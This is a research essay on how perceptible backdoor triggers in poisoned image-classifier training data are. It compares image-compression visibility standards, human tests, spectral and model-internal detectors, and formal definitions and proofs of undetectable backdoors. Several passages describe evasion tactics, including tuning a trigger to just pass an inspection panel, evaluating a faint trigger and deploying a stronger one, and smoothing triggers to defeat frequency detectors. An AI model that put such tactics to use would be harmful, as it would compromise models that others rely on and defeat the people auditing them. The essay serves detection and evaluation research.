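The standards define one just noticeable difference (JND) as the size of change that produces 75% correct answers. Mohona (2018), in *Subjective Assessment of Image Compression Artefacts on Stereoscopic Display*, traces this choice to Hoffman and Stolitzka, who designed a test for compressed images in 2014 and used the point halfway between guessing and perfect detection. If observers notice the change in a share q of trials and guess in the rest, their share of correct answers is q + (1 − q)/2, so 75% correct means they notice the change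 in half the trials.

The newest standard gives a formula for the whole curve. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in February 2026 as number 29170-3 in their catalogue. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding* (2026), the share of correct answers is

p = Φ(0.6745 · d)

where d is the size of the change in JNDs and Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve. The factor 0.6745 makes p equal 75% when d is 1.

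| Size of change (JND) | Correct answers | Noticed, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% |

Changes below one JND are therefore visible some of the time. An observer who compared 100 pairs of images that differ by half a JND would get about 63 right. Someone guessing would get at least that many right less than 1% of the time.

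The formula matches the one for sensitivity if one JND equals a d′ of about 0.95. By that conversion, WaNet's d′ of 1.23 in its inventors' test is about 1.3 JND, although the observers in that test judged single images. Both formulas assume bell curves of equal width. ISO/IEC considers this assumption reasonable for high-quality compressed images, but not necessarily for every application.

### Two forced-choice tests from 2015

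An older standard, ISO/IEC 29170-2, *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (2015), covers the light compression that devices use when they send pictures to a screen, for example from a set-top box to a television. It starts from the principle that viewers should be unaware of any compression. It calls a compression system visually lossless if observers fail to tell its output from the original under the specified conditions. The standard gives two ways to test this, both of which force the observer to choose.

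In the first test, the observer sees the original and two test images, one compressed and the other a second copy of the original, and picks the closer match. In the second, known as the flicker test, the observer sees two pictures side by side. One is the original, and the other alternates several times a second between the original and the compressed version, so any difference between them flashes on and off. The observer has to say which picture flickers.

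Flicker makes faint differences much easier to find. Mohona explains that people are most sensitive to changes that repeat about 5 to 7.5 times a second, and that the flashing also shows them where to look. The observer doesn't have to look from one picture to the other and remember the first.

Under the standard, evaluators also screen the observers' vision and follow another ISO standard for the lighting. ISO/IEC's 2020 amendment limits viewing of still images to 4 seconds and normally sets the distance so that 30 pixels fill one degree of the observer's view. For large televisions and high-dynamic-range images, which have brighter highlights and deeper shadows, it allows or requires 60 pixels per degree. On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, these distances are about 45 and 91 centimetres. At 45 centimetres, a CIFAR-10 photograph shown at its original size would be about one degree wide,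 roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

Before the test, observers practise on control images, which have defects that anyone should be able to see, and repeat each one until they get it right. More control images appear during the test to catch observers who aren't paying attention. The standard has a mandatory annex that specifies the test report and an optional one that describes how a manufacturer can certify its own system.

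### What counts as a pass

The recommended criterion in 29170-2 is that no observer identifies the right image in more than 75% of trials. Sudhama, Cutone and colleagues (2018), in *Visually Lossless Compression of High Dynamic Range Images*, call this extremely sensitive to outliers. An observer who guesses on all of eight trials has a 3.5% chance of exceeding 75% by getting seven or eight right. With ten such observers, an image that nobody could tell from the original would fail about 30% of the time. With 24 trials per observer, it would fail about 3% of the time, but the test would take three times as long.

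Sudhama and colleagues tested two compression methods for the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA), an industry group that uses a less strict criterion. Under that criterion, an image fails if observers are right more than 75% of the time on average, and is borderline if the average is lower but within one standard deviation of 75%.

The team recruited 176 people and excluded ten for poor eyesight or colour vision and six for mistakes on control trials. The rest had 4 seconds to find the flicker in each pair, with pictures alternating at 5 hertz. The older method, DSC, was visually lossless for most of the 20 test images at both levels of compression. Mohona reports that some difficult images failed in an earlier test of DSC with 25 images and 120 observers. A method found to be visually lossless on some pictures can therefore leave visible traces on others. The two methods are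 now used in millions of displays, according to Allison and Wilcox (2021) in *Subjective Quality Assessment of VESA Display Stream Compression Codecs*.

Other groups have adapted the test further. McNally, Bruylants and colleagues (2017), in *JPEG XS call for proposals subjective evaluations*, used it to compare candidates for a new compression standard. They tested 187 observers in five laboratories, let them look for 10 seconds and allowed them to answer "no decision". If p is the share of correct answers, with "no decision" counting as half, their score was

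score = 2 × (1 − p)

A score of 1 means that observers did no better than guessing. Candidates had to score above 0.5 at the heaviest compression and above 0.75 at the lightest. These limits correspond to 75% and 62.5% correct answers, or about 1 and 0.47 JND. The second limit is considerably stricter than the usual one, but both apply to the group's average, so a few observers could still notice changes that most miss.

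A small panel also leaves a lot of doubt about an image close to the limit. Testolina, Lazzarotto and colleagues (2023) calculated this uncertainty in *On the Performance of Subjective Visual Quality Assessment Protocols* for tests in which each person judges an image once. They assumed that some people see the difference and always answer correctly, while everyone else guesses. They counted the image as visually lossless if more than half of the people were guessing. When 75% of the answers are correct, there is still about a 40% chance that the image isn't visually lossless, because some of the guessers may have been unlucky. To be 95% confident that it is, the share of correct answers must be no higher than 67.5% with 40 observers, or 65% with 20.

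The same team ran both 2015 tests in three laboratories, with 20 people in each. In the flicker test, the correlation between the first two laboratories' results was only 0.64, partly because one person's answer could shift a result by five percentage points.

Their experiments also showed how much the result depends on the test. An earlier study had measured how far the images were from their originals by asking people to pick the better-looking of two pictures. Some images that measured only 0.25 JND in that study were easy to identify when they flickered. One picture, a computer-generated scene full of noise, failed the flicker test with every compression method. A measurement of 0.25 JND is therefore meaningless unless the test is named. Allison, Brunnström and colleagues concluded in *Perspectives on the definition of visually lossless quality* (2018) that a single definition of "visually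 lossless" might not be appropriate even within image coding. They proposed several levels, each tied to a way of testing.

### Fidelity and appeal

The 2015 tests give a yes-or-no answer. Cloudinary, an image-technology company, points out that compression methods that pass the flicker test usually produce large files, and that many users would accept slightly lower fidelity or want even higher fidelity. These users need a test that measures fidelity on a scale.

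ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, dates back to 1974. It sets out viewing conditions for laboratories and simulated living rooms, and methods for people to rate images, often on a five-grade scale. Every test report should also describe the pictures, observers and equipment as fully as possible. But ISO/IEC considers five-grade ratings too coarse for images that are close to their originals.

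Ratings can also measure which image people prefer rather than whether they can see a difference. In one BT.500 method, people rate the original and the compressed image without knowing which is which. When Testolina and colleagues tried it in 2023, some heavily compressed versions of the noisy computer-generated scene got better ratings than the original, because observers could see that compression had removed some of the noise and liked the result.

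The 2026 standard avoids this confusion by measuring only fidelity, not appeal. Appeal is how pleasing an image looks, regardless of the original. An altered image can have more appeal than its original, but never more fidelity. Appeal also differs from naturalness, because a dull or badly lit photograph can have little appeal without looking suspicious.

### Boosted comparisons

The method in 29170-3 is a triplet comparison. Observers compare two altered versions of a picture, with the original available as a reference, and choose the one that differs more from it. Sometimes one of the two versions is the original itself. Because observers rank many versions against each other, the results place each version on a JND scale, including versions well below the 2015 threshold.

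Most of the comparisons use boosting, which exaggerates the differences in up to three ways:

- flicker, in which both versions alternate with the original at 10 hertz
- zoom, which doubles the width and height of the pictures
- amplification, which usually doubles every pixel's difference from the original

Flicker is compulsory, while amplifying the change and enlarging the picture are optional. Using all three on a CIFAR-100 image would double BppAttack's largest change to a colour value from 5 levels to 10, double the picture's width, and make it flicker ten times a second.

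About a fifth of the answers come from plain comparisons, without zoom, amplification or automatic flicker. Observers hold down a button to see the original in place of the two versions, and must do so at least once. Analysts use these answers to convert the boosted results to a scale of how visible each change is in ordinary use.

| Test | What the observer sees | What the observer chooses | Time to look |
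|---|---|---|---|
| 29170-2, side by side | Original, a copy of it and an altered image | The closer match to the original | 4 seconds |
| 29170-2, flicker | Original beside an altered image that alternates with it | The picture that flickers | 4 seconds |
| 29170-3, boosted | Two altered versions, both alternating with the original | The stronger flicker, or "not sure" | 8 seconds |
| 29170-3, plain | Two altered versions, with a button that shows the original | The stronger distortion, or "not sure" | 30 seconds |

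The standard favours observers aged 18 to 30, since eyesight tends to decline with age, and excludes anyone who helped choose the pictures. It lets researchers recruit observers online, which makes careless answers a serious problem. Trap questions help catch these answers by pairing the original picture with a version so distorted that any attentive person would choose correctly. Every comparison also appears twice, with left and right swapped, so analysts can see whether observers contradict themselves.

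Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) tested the method before it became a standard, in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*. They compressed five pictures with five compression methods at ten strengths, which gave 250 images, and collected about 440,000 answers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They kept a batch of answers only if at least 70% were correct on questions that compared the original with the most distorted version. Only 615 of the 1,166 boosted batches and 260 of the 494 plain ones passed, so they discarded nearly half of the data.

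The check seems to have worked. Some questions showed two identical images, and in the raw data people chose the right-hand one much more often than the left. With the unreliable batches removed, they chose each side equally often. Liu and colleagues had given up on the same marketplace, but the 2024 trial suggests that such a panel can give usable results if researchers plan to discard half the answers.

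Boosting roughly doubled the measured distances. In plain comparisons, people reached 75% correct at the fourth of the ten strengths, as the researchers had expected. With boosting, they did so at about the second. The team places the threshold of the 2015 flicker test between the two. The team converted boosted results to plain ones with a quadratic curve, ax + bx², which fitted the data best when each combination of picture and compression method had its own a and b. Someone who boosted a warp or a patch therefore couldn't reuse a conversion fitted to JPEG and would need plain comparisons for their own trigger and pictures.

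### What carries over to triggers

These standards are useful mainly because they produce claims that others can check. Suppose the inventors of a trigger ran a flicker test at 45 centimetres with a 4-second limit, and reported that none of 20 people with normal eyesight found the poisoned image in more than 75% of trials. Another laboratory could repeat the test and might get a different answer, which would not be possible if the inventors had said only that the trigger was imperceptible.

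Allison and Wilcox describe flicker testing as highly conservative and expect compression to be harder to spot in everyday use. By the same reasoning, an inspector who can't find a trigger when the poisoned image alternates with its original is unlikely to notice it in the poisoned image alone.

A failure would be much weaker evidence than a pass, because the observer in these tests always has the original. Students without the original usually missed the Nashville filter, but in a flicker test the whole picture would flash and nobody could miss it. WaNet would probably do badly too, since every edge that the warp moves would jump back and forth. According to Mohona, some compression researchers similarly object that still images don't flicker, so the test may reveal differences that nobody would ever see in them. An auditor who has the original can subtract it from the image, and so has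 little use for the test.

ISO/IEC states that 29170-3 applies to the effects of compression and "not necessarily other kinds of distortions". Parts of the method depend on how compression behaves. A codec, the program that compresses and restores an image, normally has one quality setting, and lowering it makes the damage easier to see. The standard therefore judges observers by whether they pick the more heavily compressed version. For a blended picture, the share α could play the same role as the quality setting. But when a program computes a new noise pattern for each strength, the stronger pattern might happen to suit the picture better and be harder to see, and an observer who honestly reported this would look unreliable.

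The choice of pictures matters even more. A codec must handle any image its users display, so testers look for images likely to reveal its flaws. Sudhama and colleagues started with about 10,000 candidates and narrowed them down to 20, dropping those where the damage was obvious or absent, as well as impossible cases such as pictures resembling pure noise. They then cropped each picture to the region where damage was most likely to show. An attacker wants pictures that hide the change, so a test on difficult pictures could exaggerate how often people would notice a particular attack.

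Codec designers also have no reason to deceive the panel. An attacker who knew the test conditions could adjust the trigger until it just passed, or submit the faint version from the training data and later use a stronger one to set off the backdoor. The standards have no defence against this because in compression, people normally test the same version that they will use.

Finally, the 75% threshold is reasonable for television but too lenient for a security test. A viewer loses very little by noticing a slight blemish in one picture, but an auditor who notices one poisoned image may discover the whole attack. At exactly one JND, observers notice the change in half of all trials. Even at half a JND, if each image gives an independent 26% chance, someone who compares ten poisoned images with their originals has a 95% chance of noticing at least one. A security test would need a much lower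 limit, and many more answers from observers to establish it.

### Faint changes that still influence people

How low the limit should go depends on whether people can respond to a change they wouldn't report. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for such responses using noise designed to fool classifiers. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, of an omelette for instance, and asked, for example, which copy looked more like a cat. The noise in one copy was meant to make neural networks lean towards "cat", and the noise in the other towards a different class. People could look for as long as they liked.

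In the faintest version, no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The 389 participants still chose the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was statistically reliable (p = 0.002) and grew with stronger noise. A neural network that had played no part in designing the noise made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

To test whether people were simply picking the copy that looked more distorted, the researchers asked two different questions about the same pair, such as which copy looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, which wouldn't happen if they were only looking for distortion.

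An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, was more sceptical about images that fool classifiers. It found that people agreed only weakly with the machines, that agreement varied greatly between images, and that it fell to near chance after the researchers controlled for details such as the answer choices. Veerabadran and colleagues' two-question design deals with part of this criticism, because both copies come from the same photograph and people see the same pair each time. The effect they found is also very small, so the two sets of results do not differ much.

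The experiments show that very small changes to an image can affect what people choose, but they don't prove that this happens without any awareness of the changes. In a control test for a related experiment, people judged images with the computed noise to be more distorted than images with a mirrored copy of the same noise, so at least some of the noise was visible to some people.

Even so, they are a reason not to assume that people can't see a change they don't notice. Someone may sincerely report that two images look identical and still do slightly better than chance when forced to choose between them. When Liu and colleagues asked students whether a pair looked identical, they measured what the students noticed and were willing to report. The 2015 standard comes closer to measuring what people can see, because observers have to choose even when they think they are guessing. Some of this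 information is lost with the "not sure" button in the 2026 standard. In the 2024 trial, the analysts counted each such answer as half left and half right, which removed any slight leaning from the data. The team included the button because earlier research had found that it reduces mental effort.

A forced-choice test can detect an effect this small only with a great many answers. On the curve in 29170-3, 52% correct corresponds to about 0.07 JND, and 52% is two standard errors above chance only after around 2,500 answers. A panel of 20 people who each judged 50 pairs would give 1,000 answers and would probably miss the effect.

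An advantage of two percentage points is practically useless to someone inspecting images. It may not exist for most triggers, because the noise in these experiments was computed to resemble a particular class, unlike a patch or a tint. Narcissus and the distortions that Turner and colleagues added to training images are closer to this noise, because a program computed them to affect how a network recognises the picture. No one has reported whether they also influence what people think they see.

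## Triggers that people miss and software finds

Observers who had learned what BppAttack does still couldn't tell its poisoned images from clean ones, but a few lines of code probably could. At its default setting, the attack leaves only 32 evenly spaced levels of each colour. People miss this because neighbouring levels look the same to them. A program can check whether all the levels in an image belong to that set, as they almost never do in an ordinary photograph. Resizing the image or saving it as a JPEG would blur the levels and defeat this check.

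### Why a learnable trigger is hard to hide from software

A classifier can learn a trigger only if the trigger changes many images in a consistent way, and detection software looks for that consistency. The compromised classifier is itself proof that software can recognise the trigger. When Tajalli and colleagues used BppAttack to poison 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 examples, an ordinary network learned to distinguish triggered images from clean ones, although people couldn't see the difference. It assigned 99.8% of triggered images to the attacker's class and still classified 94.4% of clean images correctly.

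A defender with the same 2,500 examples, marked as poisoned, could presumably train a detector just as well. Defenders don't usually have such examples, so they have to guess what a trigger might look like or search for patterns that only a trigger would explain.

Software can also combine evidence that is too weak to use on its own. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity d′ of only 0.03 on a single image, which predicts 51% correct in a forced choice. If it adds up its scores for n independent images, the gap between poisoned and clean totals grows n times, but the random variation grows only √n times. The sensitivity for the whole batch is therefore

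√n · d′

For 2,500 images this is 1.5. Given one poisoned and one clean batch, the detector would pick the poisoned one 86% of the time. A person would have to make thousands of careful judgements to do the same.

### Traces in the frequency spectrum

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) looked for regularities using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail and sharp edges. In natural photographs, the average strength of the waves falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so waves at ten times the frequency are on average about a hundredth as strong.

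This makes faint noise easier to find. Suppose the noise is equally strong at every frequency and has only 1% of the photograph's strength at some low frequency. At ten times that frequency, it is as strong as the photograph itself. The transform also keeps the two contributions separate. If D is the transform and δ is a change added to the image x, then

D(x + δ) = D(x) + D(δ)

All the triggers the team examined left unusually strong high frequencies, for different reasons. A patch has hard edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Image generators leave traces when they enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture.

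The team then trained a detector on the spectra of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The training set contained no real triggers. On three data sets, the detector caught an average of 98.5% of poisoned images. It caught 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 images carrying a faint noise trigger from the 2019 paper that introduced the hidden-text attack. A similar detector that used pixels instead of frequencies caught 56% of these same images.

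The published accuracy figures show how many clean images the detector flagged. Half of each test set was clean, so accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, where H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate:

F = 1 + H − 2 · accuracy

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Patches caught | Blended pictures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 96.3% | 2.3% |
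| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 92.6% | 99.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 99.6% | 96.2% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then adjusted with 100 clean signs | German traffic signs | 96.0% | 45.7% | about 17% |

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 caught nearly every poisoned traffic sign, but it also flagged 63% of the clean ones. After it was adjusted with 100 clean signs, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the blended pictures. A detector of this kind needs examples of clean images from the same source. The students in the 2022 study by Liu and colleagues also did better after seeing clean examples.

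Zeng and colleagues also showed how an attacker could avoid these traces. They computed a smooth trigger, removing its high frequencies at every step of the search. It succeeded 97.25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. Blurring existing patterns succeeded 75.54% of the time on average. After further training on images with the smooth trigger, the detector correctly classified 82.49% of a mixture of clean and triggered images.

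Later attackers designed triggers with the spectrum in mind. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) places the trigger in frequencies to which the model is sensitive and proposes two defences that alter the spectrum of incoming images. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for triggers that are inconspicuous in both the image and its spectrum. It limits the l2 norm of the change in the spectrum, but this equals the l2 norm of the change in pixels, so keeping it small doesn't guarantee an ordinary-looking spectrum. The attacker also has to put the change at frequencies where photographs are already strong.

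### AI models as inspectors

General-purpose AI models that accept images could inspect far more pictures than people can. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Vision are older models, and the tests of them described earlier did not include backdoor triggers in images. Researchers would need to measure an AI inspector's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate, as they would for people.

An AI model that can run programs could check an image by counting its colour levels or computing its spectrum, instead of relying on how the image looks to it. A claim that a trigger is invisible to AI would therefore have to specify the model and the tools it was allowed to use.

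### Footprints inside the model

A trigger can also leave traces in the model that learned it. Tajalli and colleagues measured them for ten attacks on the data sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. They used three network designs, but the main comparison covers only ResNet18, with 76 combinations of attack, data set and poisoning rate.

Besides image differences, the study measured footprints in the model's parameters and in the features it computes just before giving its answer. If poisoned images form their own cluster in those features, software can separate them from clean ones. The silhouette score measures this separation, with 0 meaning that the two groups overlap and 1 that they are far apart. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, it was 0.500 for BppAttack and 0.507 for the visible BadNets patch. Although the two triggers look very different to a person, the model's features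 make their poisoned images about equally easy to separate from clean ones.

To examine the parameters, the team measured whether a few of the network's channels are unusually sensitive. Each channel is a unit that responds to some pattern. One score is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can react to a change in its input. On CIFAR-10, it was 6.09 for a clean model, 9.42 for BppAttack at 5% poisoning and 17.8 for DFBA, which puts the backdoor in a single channel of each layer.

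The table shows each attack's average position among all combinations on the same data set, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are versions of the patch and the blended picture designed to keep poisoned images from forming a separate cluster.

| Attack | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
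| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters, so no attack has the smallest in all three. The last two results were consistent across training runs. The team trained Adap-Patch and Grond 15 times each, and on two scores per attack, every run left a smaller footprint than any of 28 models with other backdoors.

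Image-difference scores tend to agree with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.69, but a good image score doesn't predict a small footprint inside the model. Within each data set, the average rank correlation was −0.09 between image and feature footprints and −0.28 between image and parameter footprints.

Tajalli and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which attacks that leave little trace in the image can leave a large one in the parameters. The evidence for this is weaker. With all data sets pooled, the correlation between image and parameter footprints was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. The parameter scores are also unstable. Retraining the same attack with different random numbers typically changed the channel-sensitivity score by about 17%.

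A defender may not be able to detect a trigger even if it leaves a measurable footprint, because most of these scores require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a defender usually lacks. Only the channel-sensitivity score can be computed from the model alone. In the same study, ten existing defences could exploit some footprints, but none was a reliable guide to stealthiness in general.

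### Why a failed backdoor looks stealthy

If a model never learns the trigger, it treats triggered images much like clean ones, so there is little inside the model to measure. For example, BppAttack on Imagenette usually works at a poisoning rate of 5% but almost never at 0.3%. The score for how much the trigger changes the network's internal responses was 59.2 at 5% and 0.394 at 0.3%. Someone who saw only the lower score might call the attack extremely stealthy.

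A backdoor that only partly works can also leave a smaller footprint. When the team trained WaNet five times on CIFAR-10 with different random numbers, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two runs with the weaker backdoors had smaller footprints.

The mismatch between images and parameters remains when failures are excluded. When the team dropped the 15 combinations that succeeded less than 60% of the time, the correlation moved from −0.24 to −0.32. The same three attacks kept the smallest footprints, even when the team required an 80% success rate, although that left Adap-Patch and Grond with only one combination each.

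### An invisible trigger with a poor score

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six attacks on its measure of stealthiness inside the model. FTrojan, which puts its trigger in the frequency spectrum, scored worst, even though it scored above 40 dB on PSNR and 1.00 on SSIM, which measure how closely the altered image matches the original. The visible BadNets patch scored best on stealthiness inside the model.

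The measure uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At several points during training, the team estimated how much information the network's last hidden layer carried about the input image and about the model's answer. They compared the estimates for the target class with the average for the other classes. A smaller difference gives a lower score, which means a stealthier attack. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets scored 0.282, WaNet 0.400, the blended picture 0.444 and FTrojan 0.550.

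The result is good evidence against using PSNR or SSIM to judge stealthiness inside a model, but weaker evidence that BadNets is stealthy there. FTrojan appeared in only one of the three test settings. In the other two, the correct-label attack by Turner and colleagues scored better than BadNets, and the gaps were smaller. The team also added random noise to the networks' internal values so that it could estimate mutual information, which developers don't normally do when they train classifiers.

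Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that BadNets blends seamlessly into the model, but their plots show its poisoned images forming a separate cluster. Tajalli and colleagues also found that BadNets left large traces in both features and parameters. Measures of what happens inside a model can therefore conflict, as image-difference scores do.

### The strictest definition of invisible

Every detector described so far looks for something specific. Steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of messages, has a definition that covers every possible detector. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) starts with two prisoners who want to plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The warden has to decide whether a letter contains a hidden message.

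Let P be the probability distribution of innocent messages and Q the distribution of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures the difference by relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum covers every possible message. The system is ε-secure if D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, and perfectly secure if D(P‖Q) = 0, which means the two distributions are identical. For triggers, P would describe clean images and Q poisoned ones.

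A limit on relative entropy is stricter than a limit on the size of the change, as one of Cachin's examples shows. Suppose an innocent message is a random string of m bits that always contains an even number of ones. A hiding scheme changes exactly one bit, which makes the number odd. The mean squared error is 1/m, which approaches zero as the message gets longer. If the bits were the last binary digits of an image with a million colour values, the PSNR would be about 108 dB. But anyone who counts the ones detects the change every time, and the relative entropy is infinite. It is also infinite for BppAttack, because ordinary photographs contain colour levels that the attack never produces.

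However, the definition doesn't require a poisoned image to resemble its original. An edit could turn one ordinary photograph into a very different one without changing the overall distribution.

### How ε limits every detector

Relative entropy limits a detector's accuracy by way of a second measure, total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of images. Any detector amounts to a set of images that it flags, so its detection rate H and false-alarm rate F satisfy

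H − F ≤ TV

If half of the images are poisoned, the detector's accuracy is ½H + ½(1 − F), which gives

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then links total variation to relative entropy, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms):

TV ≤ √(D/2)

With ε = 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1, so no detector can be more than 55% accurate, whatever its method or computing power. A detector that never flags a clean image can catch at most 2% of the poisoned ones. (Cachin uses base-2 logarithms, so 0.02 nats is about 0.029 bits in his units.)

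These limits apply to a single image. For n independent images that are either all clean or all poisoned, the relative entropies add up. Fifty images at 0.02 nats each give 1 nat, and the limit on accuracy rises to 85%. With 100 images, Pinsker's inequality no longer rules out perfect detection.

Cachin's warden knows how the system works but doesn't have the secret key that the prisoners share. A compromised classifier, however, has to contain whatever it needs to recognise the trigger, so an inspector who has the classifier can use it as a detector. If there are ten classes of equal size, the classifier assigns about 10% of clean images to the target class. If it assigns 95% of triggered images to that class, then H − F is 0.85, so TV is at least 0.85.

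To keep TV at or below 0.1, the classifier could assign at most about 20% of triggered images to the target class, and half of those would belong there anyway. So a backdoor that reliably sends images from all classes to one target can't meet ε = 0.02 against an inspector who has the model. This argument doesn't rule out small differences between clean and poisoned training images in a correct-label attack, because the model gives both the target label.

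### Why nobody can verify ε for photographs

Tests can only set a minimum for ε, because a better detector might find differences that the tested one missed. Nguyen and Tran's testers detected WaNet at a rate 44 percentage points above their false-alarm rate. If that gap is accurate, TV is at least 0.44 for those traffic signs, so by Pinsker's inequality the relative entropy is at least 0.39 nats. For BppAttack, the gap was only about 1 percentage point, so the human test gives a minimum close to zero, even though the true relative entropy is infinite.

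Proving that ε is small requires knowing both distributions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10 to the power of 7,398 possible images. The training set contains 50,000. Almost every possible photograph is missing from it, so estimating how likely each one is requires strong assumptions about what photographs are like.

Cachin recognised this difficulty and called the model's accuracy for real data the crucial issue. Hiding a message in truly random bits is perfectly secure, but, as he wrote, "no warden would allow the prisoners" to exchange random-looking strings. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) makes the same point about pictures, whose distribution is unknown and perhaps impossible to approximate reasonably. Cachin still preferred a formal definition to studies of human perception because it allows proofs about security,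 though for photographs those proofs depend on how accurate the assumed distribution is.

### Undetectable backdoors in models

Proofs of undetectability are possible for some models because the developer's training procedure draws their parameters from a known distribution. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model.

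One of the paper's constructions hides the backdoor from people who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find any input on which the honest and compromised models differ.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Finding the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still find it, so this guarantee is weaker than the one in Cachin's definition.

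*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution gives an inspector a precise description of a clean model, but nobody has such a description of clean photographs.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the proofs to deeper networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed set of random weights that compresses n input values into a smaller number m. The total variation between honest and compromised models is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing 10,000 values into 100 would make this 0.1, which limits a detector to 55% accuracy.

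These results are about the model and don't show that a poisoned image is hard to recognise. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe works the opposite way from a normal trigger, letting the attacker make a large change to an input while the output stays almost the same. The proofs also don't cover data poisoning, which most attacks in this field use. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would generally fail their test, because existing methods can find the statistical traces it leaves.

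One defence doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. The defender adds random noise to each input before classifying it, so that a small, carefully chosen change no longer has its effect. This requires a known limit on how large the attacker's change can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can respond with a larger change, which may be easier to see.

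## Why no standard has been adopted

Image-coding engineers have had an international test for visible damage since 2015, but backdoor researchers still choose, for each paper, what evidence to give that a trigger is invisible. Recent official documents on AI security from the United States and Europe include warnings about poisoned data but no test for whether people can see the poisoning.

### What official documents cover

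NIST (2025), the US standards agency, publishes a guide to attacks on machine learning. Its section on backdoors describes recent attacks as "more sophisticated and stealthy" but gives no test or threshold for stealth. "Stealthy" also does not always refer to what people can see. In one passage, NIST contrasts stealthy attacks with those that control a large share of the training data, so "stealthy" there seems to mean that the attacker has altered very few examples.

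NIST reports that results on defences against poisoning are "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods, and it calls for standardised benchmarks. But these benchmarks would measure how well defences work, not how well triggers are hidden.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a formal European standard, requires developers to check and clean their data and to record where public training data came from. It also recommends that they consider data poisoning when they assess threats. It doesn't mention backdoor triggers or whether anyone can see them.

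ETSI calls for the record-keeping because it expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If someone later reports a poisoned data set, developers can check whether they used it. This works equally well for visible and invisible triggers, so ETSI may have no need to tell them apart. ETSI does address backdoors, which its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) lists as a separate type of attack.

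An official test could exist outside these documents. ETSI has separate guidance on assessing whether a system meets its requirements, and ISO/IEC publishes its own AI standards.

### What benchmarks measure

A visibility test is of little use in a benchmark that compares defences. Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 ways of removing a backdoor from a model against eight attacks, in 122,236 experiments. They sort triggers by how much of the image they cover, whether the pattern is the same in every image, and whether it adds to the pixels, replaces them or warps them. The blended Hello Kitty cartoon therefore stays in the same category however faint it is. That is reasonable for this purpose, because the defenders in these experiments have no poisoned images to inspect.

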